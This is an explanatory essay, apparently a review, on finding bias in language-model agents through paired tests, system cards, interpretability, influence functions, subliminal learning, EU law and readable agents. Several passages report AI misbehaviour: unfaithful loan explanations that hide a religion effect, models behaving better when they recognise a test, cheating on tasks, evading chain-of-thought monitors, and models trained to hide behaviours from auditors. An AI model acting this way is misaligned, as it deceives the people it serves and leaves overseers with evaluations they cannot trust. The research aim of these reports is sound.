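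| Task and inputs | Attribute favoured | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring (1,336) | Female | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| | Associated with Black people | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| | Speaks Spanish | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans (2,500) | Female | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| | Minority ethnicity | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| | Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |
| | Proficient in English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| | Formal writing style | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Admissions (1,500) | Female | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
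| | Minority race or ethnicity | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

All the gender effects favoured women, and all the race and ethnicity effects favoured minorities. A tester might have expected the reverse, because models learn from text full of prejudice against these groups. Paired tests do not require the tester to predict the direction of a bias.

Earlier manual tests had not revealed the effects of Spanish, English proficiency or formal style. A preference for Spanish is odd because the job description did not mention languages. A follow-up test suggested that this preference partly reflects ethnicity or culture rather than a general preference for multilingual people. Formal writing would not have been on a list of protected groups, though it might stand in for education or class.

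Claude Sonnet 4 showed the religion effect, approving loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants linked to a minority religion, the same difference as in the bank example. Arcuschin and colleagues report a p-value of 9.15 × 10⁻⁷ (*z* ≈ 4.9), so more pairs must have received different decisions than the 250 in that example, probably around 350.

In one of these pairs, the two applications had identical finances and differed only in one sentence about religious affiliation. Claude rejected one, citing its debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither reply gave religion as a reason. Each reply looks reasonable alone, so a reader would have to compare the two to see the inconsistency.

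Other evidence supports the findings. Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the loan test on the smaller Gemma model with five random seeds. They found the gender effect in all five runs and the English effect in four, and no effect changed direction. Karvonen and Marks (2025) had already found gender and race effects manually with the same résumés. Those effects were larger (6 to 12 points), possibly because written reasoning reduces bias.

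Some individual results are less certain, because only 67% of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero. The variations can also change more than the intended attribute. For example, changing "Neil" to "Neila" to signal gender also makes the name much rarer. The quality check removed 42% of the proposed attributes for problems of this kind, but it was imperfect.

The table also leaves out biases that the models acknowledge. Grok 4.1 Fast has no entry for admissions mainly because it openly discussed demographic attributes. It mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its replies, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. A chain of thought that dismisses an attribute as irrelevant counts as citing it, so a model could write that religion does not matter and still let religion affect the decision, without the bias appearing in the table. A developer who wants to find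 every bias should therefore run the paired test on all attributes, including those that a model mentions.

### Small effects behind sensible explanations

These omissions, like the omission of planted hints, are compatible with the positive normalized simulatability gains that Mayne and colleagues found. The bank example shows that an omission can have little effect on how well an observer predicts the model's behavior.

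Suppose the agent explains each decision by citing the applicant's debts and never mentions religion. An observer who accepts this explanation will expect the decision to stay the same when the applicant's religion is changed, and will be right in 2,250 of 2,500 pairs.

If one case in ten in a test of explanations involved a change of religion, and that change reversed the decision in one in ten of those cases, leaving religion out of the explanations would make the observer wrong on one more prediction in a hundred. If the debts explained many of the other decisions, the explanations would still improve the observer's predictions on average.

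The paired test detects the omission because it changes only religion and counts the changes in each direction. An effect of 3.7 percentage points is a net change of 370 outcomes per 10,000 applicants. A bank's agent could therefore give correct explanations most of the time and still treat hundreds of customers differently because of their religion.

Measuring a difference of this size does not establish whether it is unfair. One common standard requires one group's selection rate to be at least 80% of another's. If the bank approved 50% of minority applicants and 46.3% of otherwise identical majority applicants, the ratio would be about 93%, well above that minimum. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) does not set such a threshold for general-purpose systems, because what counts as fair depends on the use.

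### What developers test before release

Developers publish some of their own tests in system cards, documents that describe a model's capabilities and risks. In its 2026 card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes a paired test that it calls a first-person fairness evaluation. The user gives a name that is more common among men, such as Brian, or among women, such as Ashley, and then makes an ordinary request, like asking for a fairytale. OpenAI uses another model, GPT-4o, to assess whether the replies to the two kinds of name differ in a way that reflects a harmful stereotype. It had previously found GPT-4o's ratings consistent with those of people.

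The evaluation uses more than 600 prompts that had produced high rates of bias in an earlier model, GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI estimates they are about ten times as difficult as ordinary requests, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the bias users would encounter. The published score therefore depends on that factor of ten as well as on the replies. Because the prompts were chosen for an older model's failures, they may also miss biases that only the newer model has.

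OpenAI also tested GPT-5 for political bias. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, the company used 500 prompts and measured objectivity against its own rules for ChatGPT, while acknowledging that the industry has no agreed definition of political bias. Fox News reports that OpenAI built an automated system for the test and found significantly less bias than in previous models.

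Anthropic has tested for another kind of bias by changing only the stated author of a text. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how Claude models' ratings of transcripts changed when the models were told that Claude had written them. Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism. For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. This bias does not affect loan applicants, but it matters when developers use one model to grade another.

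These examples show that developers can run paired tests before release, but they vary in what they publish. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists no section on bias in its chapters on safety, robustness, health, hallucinations, alignment and monitoring. OpenAI may have run the test without giving it a section, but a test that outside auditors can't read about gives them no assurance.

### Attributes and situations that tests miss

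The most obvious limit of a paired test is that someone has to propose the attribute. Language models make this easier, but Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure cannot find a bias that the proposing model does not suggest. An attribute that is rare in the data may also be missing from the 30 texts that model is given. Understanding the components of the model being tested might suggest attributes that nobody would otherwise have tested. Paired tests therefore do not refute the weaker reading of the third premise, that understanding is the best way to find bias.

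*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) describes a program that repeatedly rewrites open-ended questions and keeps those that reveal the most bias. A language model scores the replies, giving high scores only if the bias is irrelevant to the question and the user did not ask for it. The program can then explore subjects where bias is more likely, such as parental care in tests for sex bias. It covers more situations than a fixed list does, but the tester still chooses attributes such as sex in advance.

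Test prompts can also be unrealistic. One variation in the loan study gave an applicant called Miguel Garcia a Hindu affiliation, an unlikely combination that may affect a model differently from more typical applications. Real users also rarely state the attribute being tested, so the adaptive method can replace explicit labels with hints such as first names. Hints are more realistic but harder to interpret, because a name can suggest age and class as well as sex.

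Passing a bias test in one task or language is weak evidence about others. When Arcuschin and colleagues adapted an earlier set of bias tests to decisions by Gemma 2 9B, they found no significant demographic effects, although the original study had found some in debates and career advice. In another comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo showed six significant effects in English, one in Arabic and none in Russian. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* points out that developers may not foresee many of the tasks people will use a general-purpose system for.

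Long conversations are hard to test in pairs because the two versions soon diverge. If an agent asks users named Brian and Ashley different follow-up questions, they will give different answers, and the agent's later replies will depend on those answers as well as on the names. A tester can send the same messages in both conversations, but some may not fit the agent's replies. Letting simulated users respond naturally is more realistic, but a difference at the end could then come from any earlier turn.

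OpenAI's method of simulating the use of a new model offers a partial solution. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 real programming tasks from its own employees, kept the earlier part of each conversation fixed and had the new model write the final turn. OpenAI was looking for misbehaviour other than bias, but a tester could also change one attribute in the earlier part and compare the final turns the model writes for the two versions. This would measure the attribute's effect on one reply in a realistic context, but not an effect that builds up over many replies.

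### Models that recognise a test

A test before release predicts a model's behaviour after release only if the model behaves the same way during the test as it does in use. A model that classifies its input as a likely fairness test might treat people more equally than it would with real customers.

Paired tests are somewhat hard for a model to detect. The model normally receives one version at a time, so it cannot compare Brian's request with Ashley's, and a résumé with an ordinary name looks like any other résumé. But a loan application with a stray sentence about religion may look like a test, and a direct question about which group is smarter almost certainly does.

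Recent models often write in their reasoning that they may be taking part in a test. In the simulated programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra did this in 9.6% of cases and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 2.8%. The rate in the original conversations, which came from several models, was 0.76%. In artificial scenarios designed by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, the rate was 41.1% at one reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

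Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra's system card, published in November 2026, reports more signs of awareness of being tested than for GPT-6 Astra. The card also reports that the newer model is better at evading monitors of its chain of thought in some tests. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-6 Astra could already recognise tests without writing that it had, so counting the written signs may underestimate the problem.

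A model's behaviour can change considerably when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line stating that it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The result is tentative, comes from a single task and concerns cheating, so it does not show that models hide social biases in the same way.

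A model that responds to signs of testing could distort a paired test in either direction. If it treats both versions with unusual care, the test may miss a real bias. If it responds this way only when a text mentions a minority religion, it may favour that applicant because it treats the mention as a sign of a discrimination test. Testers cannot tell from the decisions alone whether the model would show the same preference towards real customers.

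Testers can reduce the risk by using real records and small, natural changes. They can also repeat the analysis without the pairs in which either chain of thought mentions a test. OpenAI similarly excluded simulated tasks in which either model showed awareness of being tested, and GPT-6 Astra still produced about 57% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes awareness a less likely explanation for the improvement, but the check cannot remove cases in which a model recognises the test without mentioning it in its chain of thought.

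## What access to the weights and the training data adds

A customer who suspects a screening assistant of bias can only test it by sending it more texts. The company that built the assistant can also read its probabilities, alter its weights and search the recruiters' decisions it learned from. Wahde and Virgolin do not distinguish between these levels of access in their fourth premise, which is that harmful biases are harder to find before release without understanding the learned components.

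| Access | What an examiner can do |
|---|---|
| Replies only | Compare paired inputs, delete parts of the input, ask the agent for its reasons |
| Output probabilities | Also measure shifts too small to change the reply |
| Weights | Also record the network's internal activity, change it and see whether the reply changes |
| Training data | Search for the pattern behind a bias and, with enough computing power, retrain the model without it |

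### Output probabilities

Suppose an agent approves a loan application with a probability of 0.70 and the paired version of that application with a probability of 0.66. A tester who sees the probabilities needs to run each version only once, while a tester who sees only the decisions needs about 2,100 replies to each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. If the operator has switched off random word choice, the agent approves both versions every time, and a tester can see the difference only in the probabilities.

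The advantage shrinks when the agent reasons in writing before it answers. The probability of approval then depends on the reasoning it happened to write, so the tester again has to collect many replies. Probabilities also measure the size of a bias but not its origin.

### Finding and removing a concept

Anyone who can run a model from its weights can record its activations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce for each word. Activations can contain information that the model withholds from its replies. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that refuses to tell a user their gender, even though its activations contain strong signals for "female".

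Such a signal establishes that the model has the information, but its decisions may not depend on it. To find out, researchers can remove the information and run the model again. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this for race and gender. They relied on an earlier finding that many concepts correspond to a direction in a model's activations. For gender, the method works as follows:

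1. Run the model on texts about men and texts about women, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much that number normally varies, then scale the whole list to length 1. The result is the gender direction *u*.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along *u*, and call the halfway point *b*.
4. While the model processes a new text, move every activation *v* to the halfway point along that direction:

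v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)·u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is how far *v* lies along *u*. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for women and (1, 1) for men. The direction would be (1, 0), and the halfway point along it would be 2. An activation of (2.8, 4) would become (2, 4). The first number would no longer indicate gender, and the second, which might represent experience, would stay the same.

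Karvonen and Marks tested the method on hiring. They took 111 real résumés from information technology, changed the names to suggest a different race or gender, and had models decide whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. With short prompts, four open-weight models treated the groups almost equally. The researchers then added realistic details, such as a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, in favour of Black candidates. In all the models and settings, the gaps favoured Black or female candidates.

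Removing the race and gender directions reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all of them. The method worked on real résumés even though the researchers had calculated the directions from short invented scenarios. Its side effects were small. In settings without bias, the share of accepted candidates changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by between 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. These checks matter because simply disrupting a network could also change its decisions.

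Access to the weights can help explain a gap found by a paired test. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a university's alumni network to résumés without names. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The replies alone could not show whether the models were responding to race, prestige or something else about the universities. Removing the race direction, which came from scenarios not involving these universities, greatly reduced the gap, so the models had probably inferred race from the university.

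The method shares some limits with a list of identity words. Someone has to choose the attribute and supply labelled examples, and Karvonen and Marks compared only Black with white candidates and men with women. They also report weaker results from Nguyen and Tan, who had earlier removed race information from two smaller models. This only halved the bias, and it worked poorly when the prompt's format changed. Arcuschin and colleagues later used the same résumés but did not test the intervention.

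A successful intervention shows what information a decision depends on, but not where the model learned to use it. Here the prompt clearly contributed to the bias, which appeared only when the researchers added realistic details. They suspected the diversity language in Meta's description of its culture, but the bias was about as large after they deleted that language. This result makes their explanation less likely, but doesn't show which training texts, if any, were responsible.

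### Comparing examiners with different tools

Having the weights does not guarantee that an examiner will find more. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They had trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. Some of the behaviours are biases, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

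In an earlier contest of this kind, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), three of four human teams discovered the model's hidden objective. But people cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the examiner. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it questioned the model and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

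| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Replies | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue a plain text | Control of the prompt format | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | Control of the prompt format | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue a reply that the examiner began | Control of the prompt format | 51.6% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | Weights | 22.3% |

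In the three most successful conditions, another language model generated many varied prompts for the examiner. When the examiner had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The techniques require writing the agent's side of the conversation, which a customer cannot do in a chat window, but they do not require the weights.

The effect of the five tools that used the weights depended on how the model had learned its hidden behaviour and how strongly it had been trained not to confess it. For models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Across all the models, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

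Both kinds of tool sometimes suggested an attribute that the examiner would not have thought of, which a paired test cannot do. For example, ordinary chat rarely revealed a bias towards giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The examiner then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the model.

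The weights helped with another behaviour, scepticism towards laws that regulate AI. In one model, the examiner found it through ordinary chat in only 1 of 16 runs. The examiner succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features people can often interpret, which picked out features related to AI regulation. This somewhat supports the weaker reading of Wahde and Virgolin's third premise, that understanding the components is the best way to spot bias. However, the examiner succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two tools that needed only control of the prompt format.

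The examiner did not always reach the correct answer when it had good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the examiner asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A more capable examiner might have used the same tools better.

The study is also only indirect evidence about biases that models pick up by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour deliberately, which may leave clearer traces in the weights than ordinary training does. They also trained the models not to confess, whereas a model with an accidental bias may have had no such training. They did not test output probabilities separately.

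### Estimating the influence of a training text

With the training data, an examiner can investigate which texts gave the model a bias. Nobody can retrain the model billions of times, leaving out one text each time, so examiners can use influence functions instead. *Test of Time* (2025) describes these as estimates of how a model's predictions would change if one training example counted for more or were missing.

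The calculation imagines giving a training text *z* slightly more weight. If *f* is the quantity of interest, such as the logarithm of the probability of a certain reply, then

influence of *z* on *f* ≈ ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇log p(z)

The last term, ∇log p(z), is the change in the model's weights that would most quickly make *z* more probable, and ∇f is the change that would most quickly raise *f*. *H* measures how sharply the loss on the whole training set rises as the weights move in each direction. The influence is large and positive if training on *z* moves the weights in a direction that also raises *f*.

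A much simpler model illustrates the approximation. It learns one number, the average score that recruiters gave to experienced applicants with a career gap. Three such applicants scored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, so the model learns 0.3. The influence function estimates that leaving out the highest score would lower the average by 0.1, but it would actually fall by 0.15. With 1,000 applicants, the estimate would be only 0.1% smaller than the actual drop.

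For a neural network, the main problem is the size of *H*. For a model with 8 billion weights, *H* is a table of 6.4 × 10¹⁹ numbers. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses a common shortcut called EK-FAC, which treats layers as independent and approximates each layer's part of *H*.

These estimates can be unreliable. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) compared EK-FAC with another method on a single question and answer, and both did poorly on a model with 2.8 billion weights. The researchers had searched only 400 training texts, which may partly explain the result. EK-FAC also sometimes gave different scores when rerun with the same settings. In small models, much of the influence came from words shared by the training text and the reply, while in larger models it reflected more abstract similarities.

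Shared words are a particular problem in a search for the source of a bias. A search for texts that led an agent to penalize career gaps might return texts that merely mention career gaps. Defining *f* as the difference between the agent's outputs for two paired applications can reduce this problem, because a text then scores highly only if it affects the two outputs differently.

Even accurate scores may not single out one decision, because thousands of recruiters' decisions may each have contributed a little to the gap penalty. The examiner then has to add up the scores of whole groups. A list of influential examples, like the rankings of training images in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, therefore mainly helps the examiner choose which groups to leave out when retraining.

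### Searching the training text

If the training text is public, an examiner can also search it for passages that match a reply. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for trillions of tokens. It uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of what follows. Each step of a search halves the remaining positions, so searching a trillion positions takes about 40 steps. The tool then ranks the documents that contain the longest exact matches.

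Exact matching fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored roughly 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranked.

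A matching passage shows that the text was in the training data, but the model might have written the same reply without it. Many biased replies will also have no useful match. For example, a rejection letter that cites "lack of experience" could match thousands of harmless documents, and the real reason, a career gap, would not appear in the letter.

An open corpus is more useful to someone who already suspects a particular pattern. For example, they can count how often recruiters in the corpus rejected experienced applicants with and without employment gaps, then check whether the agent shows the same difference. If it does, the data is a likely source of the bias, although the agent could have acquired it at another stage of training.

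### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Counting words and reading documents can't reveal a bias that leaves no visible sign in the data. Cloud and colleagues discovered such a case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes their experiment. A "teacher" model instructed to love owls generated sequences of numbers. Cloud's team discarded any that referred to the trait and trained a "student", another copy of the same model, on the rest. The student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Teachers with broadly harmful tendencies also passed them on through numbers.

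Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step on anything the teacher writes, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary language by having a version of GPT-4.1 nano, instructed to love dolphins, paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects. Filters removed paraphrases that changed the meaning or contained words associated with dolphins. After training on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases, a student model named dolphins 19.1 points more often than one trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles, 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not significant for owls. Even when the original sentences insulted dolphins, training on the paraphrases produced an 18.1-point preference for dolphins.

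The effect may be less robust than these results suggest. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied open-weight models trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of additional weights and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead. It also depended on the instructions before the question. In one test, a student named wolves in 97.9% of replies when those instructions matched the ones in training and in 13.0% without them, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

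This makes subliminal learning a less likely explanation for a bias that appears in many different conversations. But the experiments with GPT models used OpenAI's training service, and Nief and colleagues could not examine how it works. A developer who trains on text from another model therefore cannot rule out the effect by reading the text.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for the trait in the weights instead, without knowing what it is. They train copies of one model on several kinds of text from the same teacher, such as number sequences, summaries and code, and record how each copy's weights change. Skills should change the weights by different amounts in different copies, while the hidden trait should change them in much the same way in all of them. The estimated direction of the trait is proportional to

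S⁻¹ · Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change and *S* measures how much the changes vary between copies. Multiplying by S⁻¹ reduces the directions that vary most, which mainly represent skills.

Egan and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-7B with animal preferences. They removed the direction from a copy of the model that they had not used to calculate it, which suppressed the preference without harming performance on the task. When they changed the weights much further along the same direction, the model mentioned the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. An examiner could therefore discover the trait without first thinking to look for animal preferences.

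The method always returns a direction, whether or not a hidden trait exists, so someone still has to interpret it. It also needs several sets of text from the suspected teacher. The experiments used one model and only LoRA, so they do not answer Nief and colleagues' criticism.

Subliminal learning is the clearest case in which inspecting the data fails and examining the model's components could help. But anyone who thinks to ask the student model for its favourite animal can expose its preference for owls. As another precaution, Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model generated the training text and testing that model directly.

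### What European law requires

Outside examiners can see more than a conversational agent's replies only if the developer agrees or the law requires it. The EU AI Act includes duties to examine data for bias, publish a summary of training content and explain some individual decisions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed some of these duties.

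Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take steps to prevent and correct them. Providers' data practices must also cover how the data was collected and where it came from. As of December 2026, the duty does not yet apply. Under the amendment, it starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Most systems on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

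A company that builds a screening assistant on another company's language model may never have seen that model's training data. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the assistant's provider needs to comply. This duty also starts to apply to listed uses in December 2027.

Checking for bias can require sensitive information, such as people's ethnicity or religion. A new Article 4a already allows providers and deployers (organisations that use an AI system) to process such data for this purpose under strict conditions, including that other data, such as synthetic data, would not be effective. A paired test with invented applicants may therefore remove the legal justification for using real people's data. The rules also forbid giving other parties access to the sensitive data, which could make an independent audit harder.

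Providers of general-purpose models have a separate duty to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary should help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office could enforce it from 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models on the market before the duty began.

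The official template covers public and private datasets, text collected from websites, user data and synthetic data. From a completed summary, an examiner could learn, for example, that a model was trained on other models' output, and investigate further. But the Act calls for a summary that is broad rather than technically detailed, so it will not contain the individual texts needed to calculate influence or search for a passage. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five published summaries by 12 January 2026, and none from the major providers that had released updated models.

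Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses a listed high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The amendment left this article's starting date at 2 August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply to listed uses until December 2027, so the right may have little practical effect before then.

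The employer or bank that uses the agent must provide the explanation, but may have access only to the agent's replies. Article 86 also does not require a test of whether the explanation is faithful. An employer could tell candidate B that the decision rested on B's qualifications and experience without either of them knowing about the gap penalty. The AI Office is in a stronger position with the systems it supervises, because the amendment allows it to order companies to provide access to those systems as well as explanations.

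## Agents built to be readable

An employer who had the screening assistant's formula could explain candidate B's score in one line, including the penalty for the gap. Rudin argues that every model used for high-stakes decisions should be this easy to explain, and that researchers should replace black-box models instead of explaining them.

### The case for replacing black boxes

A readable model is its own explanation, so the two cannot disagree. A separate explanation that agrees with a black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person affected cannot tell which cases those are. Anyone who then tries to fix an error has to check both the black box and its explanation.

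Rudin rejects the usual defence of black boxes, that they are more accurate, for data in tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms varied by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it let the team correct the data and discover false assumptions.

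CORELS, the machine-learning program that produced the three-rule alternative to COMPAS, searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ · number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The version that Rudin prints predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Anyone can check these three rules and object that the first treats men and women differently. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person, so if clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain an error.

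Rudin proposes a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally good interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Either rule could affect companies that sell risk scores. Conversational agents are a harder case, because customers' messages are text and most of Rudin's evidence about accuracy concerns tabular data.

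### Five principles for conversational agents

Wahde and Virgolin extended the argument to conversation in their 2021 position paper, which proposes five principles:

- **Interpretability:** the agent makes decisions through operations that people understand, such as searching, sorting and comparing.
- **Inherent capability to explain:** it can describe those operations to a user in non-technical language.
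- **Independent data:** it stores facts separately from procedures, so that a museum guide can become a city guide with a new set of facts.
- **Interactive learning:** a person teaches it in conversation, without a huge collection of training text.
- **Inquisitiveness:** it suggests ways to extend what it has learned, and adopts only those that the person approves.

The principles permit black boxes for recognising what a user wants and for varying the wording of replies, but not for making decisions.

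A later paper describes a working system. Wahde and Virgolin (2022), in *DAISY*, use the question "Which is the largest city in France?" as an example. When a question matches a pattern that DAISY has stored, the program runs the sequence of operations attached to that pattern:

1. Find all items in the category "city".
2. Keep those that belong to France.
3. Sort them by population, largest first.
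4. Take the first item.
5. Read off its name.

Each operation has a description, which the program fills in with the current values, as in "I retrieved all items in the city category". If the user asks for an explanation, DAISY joins these descriptions. The explanation is faithful because it lists the operations that produced the answer.

DAISY's explanation also applies to more than one question. After learning the sequence for France, DAISY finds other countries in its database and offers to generalise the sequence to them. If the teacher agrees, the same five steps answer the question for Italy or Spain, and a user who has read the explanation for France knows how DAISY will handle them. Wahde and Virgolin's first premise, that an explanation covers only one event, is a claim about black boxes, and DAISY is an example of the alternative they want.

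### Higher precision, lower recall

Wahde and Virgolin compared DAISY with DF-Net, a neural network for dialogues about specific tasks, on two public collections. KVR contains requests to an in-car assistant about navigation, weather and appointments, and MWOZ contains requests about hotels, restaurants and tourist attractions. DF-Net had learned from the full training sets, while DAISY learned from one example per category, or three per collection. To help DAISY handle rewordings, the researchers added the Universal Sentence Encoder, a neural network that turns sentences into lists of numbers, and matched each request to the most similar one DAISY had learned.

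They scored the facts in each reply, such as a name or a time. Precision is the share of supplied facts that were correct, and recall is the share of required facts that the agent supplied.

| Collection | DF-Net precision | DAISY precision | DF-Net recall | DAISY recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KVR | 68.3% | 92.3% | 57.6% | 32.1% |
| MWOZ | 29.6% | 86.5% | 42.2% | 20.5% at most |

For every 100 facts that the KVR replies should have contained, DF-Net supplied about 58 and added 27 wrong ones. DAISY supplied 32 and added 3 wrong ones. Which system is better depends on whether a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

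DAISY's recall on MWOZ is uncertain because the published results appear to contain an error. Wahde and Virgolin report 20.5% for both recall and F1, which is 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall). With a precision of 86.5%, a recall of 20.5% would give an F1 of about 33%. The 20.5% is probably the F1 score, which would make recall only about 12%, since the recall and F1 figures for the individual categories are also identical.

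Recall was low partly because DAISY had learned only one type of request per category and one form of reply, so it gave the time of an appointment but left out the date and who was coming. More teaching might have improved recall somewhat. However, the evaluation covered only the first request in each dialogue.

A simpler test used 45 requests per collection, all variations on what DAISY had learned. DAISY's precision was necessarily 100%, because it could not retrieve a wrong fact on these requests. Its recall was 81.5% for KVR and 75.0% for MWOZ, well above DF-Net's 60.7% and 41.7%. But GPT-3, with only two examples in its prompt, had a recall of 73.3% and 85.8% and a precision of 85.3% and 97.2%. GPT-3 had the advantage of a database with at most three items, but it had no special training for the task, and OpenAI has since released several generations of much more capable models.

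### France's second-largest city

Wahde and Virgolin's 2021 example of how an agent would find the second-largest city in France is a good test of what readability achieves. The agent collects all French cities, sorts them in ascending order of population, takes the second and returns its name. Ascending order puts the smallest first, so this procedure finds the second-smallest city.

If the database held Paris, Marseille, Lyon and Nice, the agent would answer Lyon instead of Marseille. With only the three largest cities, it would correctly answer Marseille, because the second of three items is the same in either order. A developer who tried the procedure on a very small database could therefore miss the mistake.

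The agent's explanation is faithful. The agent tells the user that it sorted the cities in ascending order and took the second. An attentive reader can see from this that the answer is wrong and will usually be wrong for other countries too. Correcting one word fixes the procedure for all of them. An explanation of a neural network's wrong answer rarely makes the remedy so clear.

Yet the same error appears in the paper's procedure, in the explanation and in a sample dialogue where a user teaches the agent the procedure and the agent replies "Understood". Readability made the mistake easy to find, but somebody still had to read carefully. A tester who knew the answer would probably also have found it by asking the agent about France.

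### Where bias can still get in

DAISY explains what it did after recognising a request, but not how it recognised the request. In one test, a user wanted an Indian restaurant in the north. The sentence encoder matched this to a request for information about a named restaurant, and matched the word "restaurant" to Restaurant Alimentum. DAISY then described a place serving modern European food. When Wahde and Virgolin required exact matches, DAISY replied that it did not understand.

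The user could see this mix-up in the steps, but not the reason for the match, which lies inside a neural network. Choosing which sequence to run is also a decision. If the encoder misread refund requests more often when they were written in a particular dialect, a shop's agent could treat those customers worse even if every step it listed was accurate. Wahde and Virgolin suggest that the agent ask for confirmation when the match is weak, which would help in those cases but not when a wrong match is strong.

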